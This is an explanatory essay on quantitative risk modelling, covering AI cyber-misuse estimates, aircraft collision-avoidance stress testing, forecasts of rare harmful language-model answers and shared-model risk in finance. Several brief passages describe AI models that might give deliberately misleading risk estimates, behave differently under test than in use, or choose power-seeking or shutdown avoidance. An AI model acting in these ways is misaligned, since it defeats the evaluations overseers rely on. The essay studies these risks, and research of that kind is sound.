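*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of attack. In one of them, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group encrypts a company's files, steals copies and demands a ransom averaging about $100,000.

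The team chose this scenario by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Such combinations run into the hundreds, so they kept only those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to get worse with AI. They then divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They left out any stage whose failure wouldn't stop the attack.

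For the world without AI, the team used figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These records are patchy, since attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the estimates. To test whether such a review works, the team had secretly given one reviewer false values for 3 of 12 probabilities, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one expert, and it doesn't show that he would also notice a missing stage, which was the harder task for the mechanics who looked at incomplete fault trees.

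The next step links the estimates to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. The team chose two from a list of 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, they asked experts to suppose it was the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably solve, and to estimate the chance of success at a given stage. They asked similar questions about the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage. Anyone can then test a new model on the benchmark and look up the matching estimate.

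The ransomware model has ten numbers to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts did this twice, with a discussion in between. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges and calculating the damage each time. Each draw used only one expert's answers. Suppose one expert expects 2,000 attacks a year with a 5% success rate, and another expects 6,000 with a 15% success rate. Averaging their answers first gives 4,000 attacks at 10%, or 400 successful attacks. Calculating each expert's total separately gives 100 and 900, which average 500.

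This preserves one kind of dependence, but within a single expert's range, the simulation treats the number of attackers and their success rate as unrelated. A crime that works more often will probably attract more criminals, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that the simulation omits this link.

### What the nine models showed

The team ran the simulations in October 2025 for two levels of AI capability. The lower level matched the best public results they had at the time, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The higher level was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

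| Type of attack | Attackers | Change in expected damage at the October 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud that redirects payments | Amateurs | Largest rise |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three criminals | Rise |
| Stealing and selling login details | One to three criminals | Rise |
| Overloading websites | Organized criminals | Rise |
| Ransomware, small companies | Organized criminals | Rise |
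| Ransomware, large companies | Organized criminals | Fall |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | State-level hackers | Rise |
| Sabotage of a large power company | State-level hackers | Rise |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | A leading state's top hackers | Fall |

The estimated damage was significantly higher with the stronger AI than with AI at the October 2025 level. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more from AI, and none of the four numbers in the equation accounted for most of the increase across the nine models. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

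The two decreases are suspicious because attackers can always ignore a tool that doesn't help them. Human experts had provided estimates only for the model of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight models, the team prompted an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its written reasons suggest that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers, but the team also found a statistical cause. Claude often gave a much narrower range when estimating the effect of AI assistance than it did for the scenario without AI.

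That matters because of how the simulation turns a range into an average. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the average is:

Average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 20 attacks a year, with a range from 10 to 90 and an average of 30. With AI, the best guess rises to 22, but the range narrows to 16 to 28, so the average is 22. The model therefore shows attacks falling by more than a quarter, even though the best guess rose by 10%.

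The largest rise also calls for caution because it is in email fraud, which depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests that. AI may well help fraudsters write convincing emails, but a score on hacking puzzles is weak evidence of how much it helps.

### How uncertain are the estimates?

The ransomware model for small companies is the only one where the team could compare human and AI estimates. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if one estimator's figures for attackers, attacks and damage are each half of another's, the expected damage is one-eighth as high. In the full model, the increase in risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the AI's.

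If the human experts are right, the eight models that relied on AI estimates probably understate the danger. But the human experts have no track record on these questions either, and some of their answers were odd. One gave a value with AI assistance that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The human estimates were also very lopsided. At least three-quarters of the simulated results were below the average increase in risk. A few very high estimates can raise the average this much. For example, if eight of nine experts think AI doubles the damage and the ninth thinks it multiplies it by 20, the average is a fourfold increase. Anyone who sets a limit on expected damage is then relying heavily on the ninth expert's estimate.

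The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage might vary from year to year. If experts were certain that an attack would cost $10 billion and had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. The simulation would then show no chance of expected damage above $1 billion, even though there would be a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $10 billion. The difference matters for laws such as California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

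### Starting from the system instead of the attack

SaferAI's method starts with known types of attack, so it can easily miss a danger that has no precedent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system. It argues that the usual engineering approach fits AI poorly because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way they can divide a power grid. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody designed or foresaw. The paper compares assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

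The framework groups possible hazards by aspects of the AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what it has access to, such as the internet or a company's files) and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider what could go wrong if the system does something well and if it does it badly. For example, a system that writes excellent code might help a criminal, and one that writes careless code might leave a hospital's software open to attack.

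Assessors then trace pathways to harm in both directions. Working forwards, they might start with an AI that can write code and has access to a company's network, and ask what harm could follow. Working backwards, they might start with a hospital that has lost its patient records, and ask what abilities and access an AI would need to cause that loss. The backward search resembles a reverse stress test and may find combinations that a forward search misses.

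Instead of exact probabilities, they use bands, each covering a range such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Murray and colleagues describe the suggested calculation as:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

Bands reflect uncertainty better when there is little data, but they widen quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three probabilities has a range spanning a factor of ten, the range for their product spans a factor of 1,000. Bands can also hide important changes. AI could double a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without moving it into a higher band, while a much smaller increase near the edge of a band could change the rating.

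The wider search also produces far more scenarios than anyone can study in detail. Under the framework, assessors should record their evidence and assumptions. A reviewer can then see which hazards they considered and the reasons for each rating, although the list can only include pathways that somebody thought to trace.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, treats safety as a control problem and doesn't assign probabilities. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. They look for four kinds of unsafe control: failing to act, acting when it does harm, acting at the wrong time, and stopping too soon or continuing too long. Finally, they ask why a controller might do each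 of these things.

STPA could help catch mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back emergency cooling that was working. An analyst using STPA would ask when reducing the cooling could be dangerous and what might lead an operator to do it.

An AI company could apply the same questions to the team that suspends users who misuse its model. The team might fail to suspend an attacker, act too late, lift a suspension too early, or lock out a hospital's security staff during an attack. It might miss an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, because it reviews each account separately and each looks harmless. In that case, every part of the system is working as designed, so there is no failure rate to enter in an equation.

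The company could fix this by reviewing related accounts together, without knowing how likely the problem was. But STPA can produce a long list of such problems, and it doesn't show which will cause the most damage or whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. The company still has to judge likelihood to make those decisions.

### Detailed scenarios or a map of causes

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to make such estimates reliable. They compared SaferAI's approach with a Bayesian network that Jackson and others had proposed. In a Bayesian network, arrows connect causes to effects, and the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI also uses one, but mainly to combine the stages of one attack. Jackson's version covers a wider set of causes, including what defenders do,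 and estimates whether the overall threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as pausing the release of a model.

A network like this makes it easy to update an estimate. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI gives criminals serious help. They put the chance of a certain kind of attack within a year at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. If such an attack happens, the probability that the AI gives serious help rises to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 56%.

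Bayesian networks can require many estimates. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten other yes-or-no events needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their outcomes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

Simpler models usually avoid estimating how their inputs are related by assuming that they are independent, but this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others too. Estimating these relationships is a lot of work because five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45.

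Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models and comparing their results, as climate scientists do. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard would prevent the most. Such agreement would be useful, although less so if both models rely on the same experts and benchmarks. Jackson's co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, so the comparison comes largely from people who developed the methods.

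### Coverage, expert judgement and checking the results

The workshop left three large problems unsolved, one of which is coverage. Nine types of attack are only part of cybercrime, so their combined damage is closer to a minimum than a total. A regulator judging whether a model is safe enough needs an upper limit on the damage, and there is no accepted way to decide how many scenarios are enough.

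It is also unclear whose judgement to use. Few people understand both cyberattacks and AI well, and they are expensive to consult. Skilled general forecasters might do as well on some questions, but nobody knows whether they would on technical questions about a single stage of an attack. AI estimators are cheap and fast, but they would be assessing how dangerous similar models are. A future model that detects the purpose of the questions might deliberately give misleading answers.

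The hardest problem is checking the results. The catastrophes these models are meant to help prevent haven't happened, so analysts can't compare predictions with outcomes. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Measuring what AI adds will also become harder, because there may soon be few attacks without it for comparison.

Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give some participants access to an AI and others none, then compare how well each group completes a task. If experts predicted that AI would raise novices' chance of success from 10% to 40% and the study finds a rise to only 15%, that stage of the model needs correcting. Researchers can run such studies with amateurs, but they can't recruit a foreign intelligence agency. The studies also test only existing AI, while the risk models are supposed to cover future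 AI too.

### Can the numbers keep up?

Critics can object that putting numbers on AI harm is hopeless because nobody can list every way AI might cause harm, and AI improves faster than experts can revise their estimates.

The first half of the objection is right about SaferAI's current models. An attack that never happens today has a baseline of zero attackers, and a percentage increase on zero is still zero. Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new threats need a different approach. In the methodology paper, they also mention the leak term, a standard way to allow for unknown routes to success, but they set it to zero for simplicity. Zero is almost certainly too low, and using it resembles leaving the chance of a flawed argument out of a risk estimate, which Ord and his co-authors warned against.

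There is also good evidence that AI models are quickly getting better at cybersecurity tasks. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20%, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Different test conditions may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. Meanwhile, building a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

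In SaferAI's method, experts estimate the risk at several levels of AI ability in advance, so they don't have to start again with every new AI. This helps until an AI model can solve the whole benchmark. Every stronger model then gets the same estimate, however much more dangerous it is, and the experts need harder tasks. The estimates can also go out of date even if the AI doesn't change, for example when criminals change their methods or companies improve their defences. The nine risk models leave out any response by defenders. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards, which makes the estimates too high for an AI whose safeguards work.

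Workshop participants generally thought that developers should revise risk models on fixed dates and also when something important changes, such as when a much stronger AI is released or a new kind of attack appears. That requires a record of the assumptions behind each number and someone with the time and money to check them. Participants doubted that the field has enough time or money for this.

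Defenders of the method also argue that explicit numbers make mistakes easier to find, and SaferAI's results support them. The team noticed that expected damage from espionage had fallen and traced part of the fall to the AI's narrow ranges. The team would probably have missed the problem if the AI had only written that the effect on espionage was "limited".

It is less clear that real outcomes will make mistakes apparent in the same way. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, that would be strong evidence against the model. But better defences could also keep damage down, and estimates of actual damage are poor. People might still notice if a predicted tenfold increase didn't happen, but a prediction that damage will rise by a third could be wrong for years without anyone being able to tell.

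Jackson and colleagues conclude that a rough model may be good enough to decide which safeguards to work on first, but not to decide whether a risk is below a legal limit. Murray and colleagues similarly consider their nine models useful for comparing risks and seeing which way they are moving. Even those uses require care, since expected damage moved in the wrong direction in two of the nine models, at least partly because of how the AI gave its ranges. A company that trusted the ranking would also have put ransomware against large companies near the bottom of its list.

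## Aircraft and language models: searching for rare failures

SaferAI's experts had to estimate how often cyberattacks would succeed because nobody can repeat a real attack thousands of times and count the results. Engineers can test a collision-avoidance program or a language model that many times, at least in a simulator. But when failures are rare, counting them takes an enormous number of trials.

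Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The earlier example of 1,000 plant-years without a surprise used this rule. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a safety threshold for aircraft of one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that through flights alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft.

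### Proving that a driverless car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

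Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, analysts would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe enough by test-driving them before release.

At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo (2026), which grew out of Google's project, reports more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It drove those miles while running a taxi service, so the evidence came after release. One death, whoever was at fault, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because crash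 rates vary widely from place to place.

Less extreme outcomes provide better evidence because there are more of them to count. Waymo reports that over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The 94% figure compares about 3 crashes with the about 50 that human drivers would have had. A fleet that averages up to 9 such crashes over that distance could have only 3 by luck, but even 9 would be more than 80% below the human figure.

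The company calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that federal rules require. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin. Waymo's later figures show fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin too, but they cover a different period and a more serious kind of crash.

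The record also covers only the conditions the cars drove in. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so hundreds of millions of miles there provide little evidence about driving on ice. In October 2026 the company announced a new version of its Ojai vehicle. Miles driven by earlier cars are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and the 3/N formula can't determine how alike they are.

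*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises a different objection, that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, even though developers do years of other tests before it reaches the road. The author and colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

For example, engineers might think that a car's true rate is either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles. If they start out 90% confident in the lower rate, 50 million miles without a death raise their confidence to about 99%. If they start at 50%, the same miles raise it to only about 90%. This is a more realistic way to reason, but much of the argument is then about which starting figure is justified. Strong claims remain hard to prove, according to the post.

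### Searching for the most probable collision

Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm selects events in a simulator to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. When two aircraft get too close, ACAS X issues instructions to the pilots to climb, descend or hold their course. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

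Some failures are easy to find but hardly worth knowing about. A pilot who dives at another aircraft at the last moment will defeat almost any safety system. The algorithm therefore looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), where s_T must be a failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation at that step, and T is the final step. The reverse stress tests for banks similarly searched for the most plausible damaging scenario, but this search has to find a whole sequence of events.

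The algorithm learns from a reward, which at each step is log p(xₜ | sₜ). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more probable sequences score higher. At the end, the algorithm receives a bonus for a near-collision or, if there was none, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. Flights that came closer to a near-collision are therefore penalized less. If the bonus is large enough, the algorithm first finds a failure and then looks for a more probable one.

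In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. For two-aircraft encounters, the simulator drew them from a statistical model of US radar data. The search worked as follows:

1. The program starts each flight from the same positions and picks a random seed, a number that fixes the pilots' next moves. The same list of seeds always replays the same flight.
2. In situations it has seen before, it usually picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward that followed that seed, N counts visits to the situation, n counts uses of the seed, and c sets how much the program explores. It also tries new seeds from time to time.
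3. When it reaches a new situation, it adds it to its records and finishes the flight with random moves.
4. It scores the flight, updates the averages and starts again.

After 2,000 flights, it returns the one with the highest reward.

### How ACAS X failed

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The algorithm was designed to cause failures, so these percentages aren't failure rates. Lee and colleagues also cite random simulations of about six million encounters, in which ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

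Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other when ACAS X told a pilot to climb. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond, and the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed the instruction and climbed towards it.

The three-aircraft search exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to agree which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Every part worked as designed, but in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and ACAS X gave them identical instructions, so they converged without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

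Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the system it was due to replace, and rewarded the algorithm for making one fail while the other kept the aircraft apart:

| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Failing flights found | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions that led to them | 10 | 22 |

ACAS X alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary alarms, and in some of the 28 flights the delay left too little time to avoid the other aircraft. ACAS X is still safer on average. In the large random simulations, it reduced near-collisions by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. The table is weaker evidence of which system is safer, because its counts depend partly on how well the search worked.

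A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the algorithm may have missed one.

### From a search to a probability

Even finding the most probable failure doesn't reveal the total risk. Suppose the search returns the likeliest failing flight, which has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and 10,000 other failing flights each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. Together, the others have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times that of the likeliest one.

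Importance sampling estimates the total. An engineer makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulator, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change. If p(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The engineer draws N scenarios from the altered simulator, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

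For example, suppose two aircraft nearly collide only if one pilot turns sharply and the other climbs suddenly. Each maneuver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, independently of the other, so the true probability of a near collision is one in a million. In the simulation, the engineer raises both chances to 1 in 2. About 250 of 1,000 simulated encounters then end in a near collision, each with a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. The estimate is 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, which is one in a million, with a standard error of about 5%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 300 million encounters to be as precise.

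Adaptive stress testing can show the engineer which disturbances to make more common, but both methods depend on p. If the pilots are avoiding the same storm, one might climb suddenly in 1 of every 10 cases in which the other turns sharply. The true probability of both happening is then 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. The engineer could not detect this mistake from the simulations alone, but if they discover it later, they can correct the weights without repeating the simulations.

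Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the same problem with an AI system that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures gives 94% accuracy, and reversing the numbers gives 86%. Weighting the results by the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. The choice of pictures changes this result by only a few percentage points, but when failures are rare, testing with a similarly unrepresentative mix of cases can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

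Neither method can find a type of failure that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a sensor fault happens in 1 of every 100,000 encounters and causes a near-collision on its own, raising the total risk from 1 to 11 in a million. If the simulator assumes perfect sensors, as the one for ACAS X did, the estimate stays at 1 in a million no matter how many encounters the engineer runs. Adding sensor faults at their true rate would hardly help, since 1,000 encounters would have only a 1% chance of including one.

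He and colleagues warn that differences between simulation and reality can make a system look safer than it is. These differences can also make it look more dangerous. The ACAS X simulator left out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft, so Lee and colleagues thought it made sudden, aggressive manoeuvres too common.

### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Developers of language models also run into the 3/N limit. They usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but it may answer billions once it is in use.

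In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by using its elicitation probability, the chance that it gets a harmful answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Like the distance between two aircraft, this probability shows how close a test with a harmless result came to failure.

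They then use extreme value theory, which analysts also use for trading losses, to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
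3. They extend the line to a larger n. The score that only 1 query in n should reach is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back to a probability.

The line implies that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With invented figures for the first two rows, the forecast would be:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
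|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measurements. If the measured figure for 1,000 queries had been 1 in 3 million instead, the forecast for a million queries would be about 1 in 2,700, an eighth as high.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

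For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had an AI write 100,000 queries about how to make each one. They forecast from as few as 100 queries, then checked the results against much larger sets. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text for each substance. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest:

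| Forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The average error was a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. When the forecasts ran from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The extreme value method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For a developer, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

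The method did better in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 complete answers to each query and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

They also tested whether ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would make it choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. The typical error was again small, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not match how it would act on real tasks.

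A forecast of the single worst query can miss risk that is spread across many queries. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Blocking only the queries that usually get harmful answers would barely reduce this risk.

The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend that far, since each tenfold increase is only a short step along the line. This is optimistic, because the line is based on ten points and some of their forecasts had very large errors even over shorter extrapolations. They also used models from 2024, so the error rates may be different for newer ones.

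### When users adapt or the model behaves differently

These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. He and colleagues separate conditions that don't depend on the system, such as the weather, from those that respond to it, such as people trying to defeat its safeguards. Radar records are a reasonable guide to pilots' behaviour because pilots don't look for ways to make ACAS X fail. But people who want harmful answers from a language model look for its weaknesses and share what works. If a trick that appeared in 1 of every 100,000 queries spreads to 1 of every 100, it produces a thousand times as many harmful answers.

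A developer can prepare for this by searching for the queries most likely to break the model. Jones and colleagues note that this search may find queries too strange for anyone to send, or miss kinds of weakness it wasn't designed to find. They also suggest drawing test queries from past use and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. This would help the developer notice gradual changes in what people ask, but may be too slow if a new trick spreads within hours.

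Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when tested, even if the test queries match real ones perfectly. Suppose a model never fails in tests but fails once in 10,000 real conversations. Three million clean tests would suggest a failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate is a hundred times as high. More tests would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, and elicitation probabilities measured in those tests would also be misleading. Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, but they can only check whether this has worked by examining real conversations, where failures can already do harm.

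## AI agents in finance: shared models and simultaneous reactions

Tests of a language model usually cover one copy at a time. But a bank, an insurer and a hedge fund may all run copies of the same model, and if one misreads a piece of news, all three copies can misread it on the same morning. If the copies are AI agents, which take actions such as placing trades, all three may trade on the mistake before anyone notices it.

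The damage can also build up slowly. The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. Investors in mortgage securities had a similar problem before 2008 because many of them relied on the same few rating agencies.

A firm can't assess the risk of sharing an AI supplier by checking only its own systems, because its records don't show how many competitors depend on the same supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a firm's AI can be accurate, fair and well supervised while the firm has no rehearsed way to carry on if its one outside supplier changes the model or goes offline.

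There is no history of losses from such an event, so the methods that traders use to estimate their worst losses have no data to draw on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, describes the evidence on failures that spread between systems through AI as sparse, but the consequences as potentially serious. The agents lack this history too. The EU's systemic risk board, the ESRB (2025), published a report warning that AI's reliance on past data makes it struggle with unforeseen tail events and may lead to excessive risk-taking.

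### How far firms have adopted agents

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told MPs on 1 April that firms did not yet appear to be using generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more of it. Her assessment does not show how many agents firms were using. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) planned to run their fourth survey of AI use later in the year.

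ECB researchers cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the US and other large markets. Most of these are presumably specialized programs that different firms build and train separately. Newer agents based on language models have also started to appear, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists services that already let them manage real money, including some for retail investors.

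*Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) gives the best available figure on shared suppliers: the top three providers account for 44% of the third-party AI models that UK financial firms use. This share doesn't show how much money those models control, or whether they make decisions or only summarize documents. It could also understate how much firms depend on the same models, since two suppliers may sell products built on the same underlying model.

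### Why adding agents doesn't dilute a shared flaw

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out what a shared model does to the risk of a whole population of agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start from the formula banks use for loans:

Expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

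A £1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if it happens has an expected loss of £8,000. The version for an AI agent is:

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

An agent's blast radius is how much it can affect. Suppose an agent manages £1 billion, has a 1% chance each year of making a serious mistake, and would lose a tenth of the money if it did. The expected loss is £1 million a year. For 100 such agents it is £100 million a year, whether or not they use the same model.

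Sharing a model changes the tail. Suppose agents manage £100 billion in equal parts, and each still has a 1% chance of a serious mistake in a year. In one case their mistakes are independent. In the other, a flaw in the shared model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all of them fail together, and separate mistakes account for the rest of each agent's 1%. The table gives the expected shortfall at 99%, or the average loss in the worst 1% of years:

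| Number of agents | Independent mistakes | With a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 billion | £10 billion |
| 10 | £1.4 billion | £2.3 billion |
| 100 | £0.4 billion | £1.4 billion |
| 1,000 | £0.2 billion | £1.2 billion |
| No limit | £0.1 billion | £1.1 billion |

Spreading the money over more agents makes their separate mistakes average out, but the shared flaw hits the same £100 billion however many agents there are. If L is the total loss and Z records whether the shared model has failed, a standard inequality gives the minimum:

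ES(L) ≥ ES(E[L | Z])

E[L | Z] is the average loss once Z is known. Here it is £10 billion if the flaw strikes and about £0.09 billion if it doesn't. The worst 1% of years contains all of the 0.1% in which the flaw strikes, so the minimum is:

(0.1% × £10 billion + 0.9% × £0.09 billion) / 1% = £1.08 billion

Nagaraj and Lee prove that such a floor exists however large the population grows. Its height depends on numbers that nobody has. If the flaw's yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, the floor in this example would be £0.2 billion, and at 1 in 200 it would be £5 billion. They stress that their own parameters are illustrative too, and describe their figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". They do not solve how to estimate real values.

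### Would a second model help?

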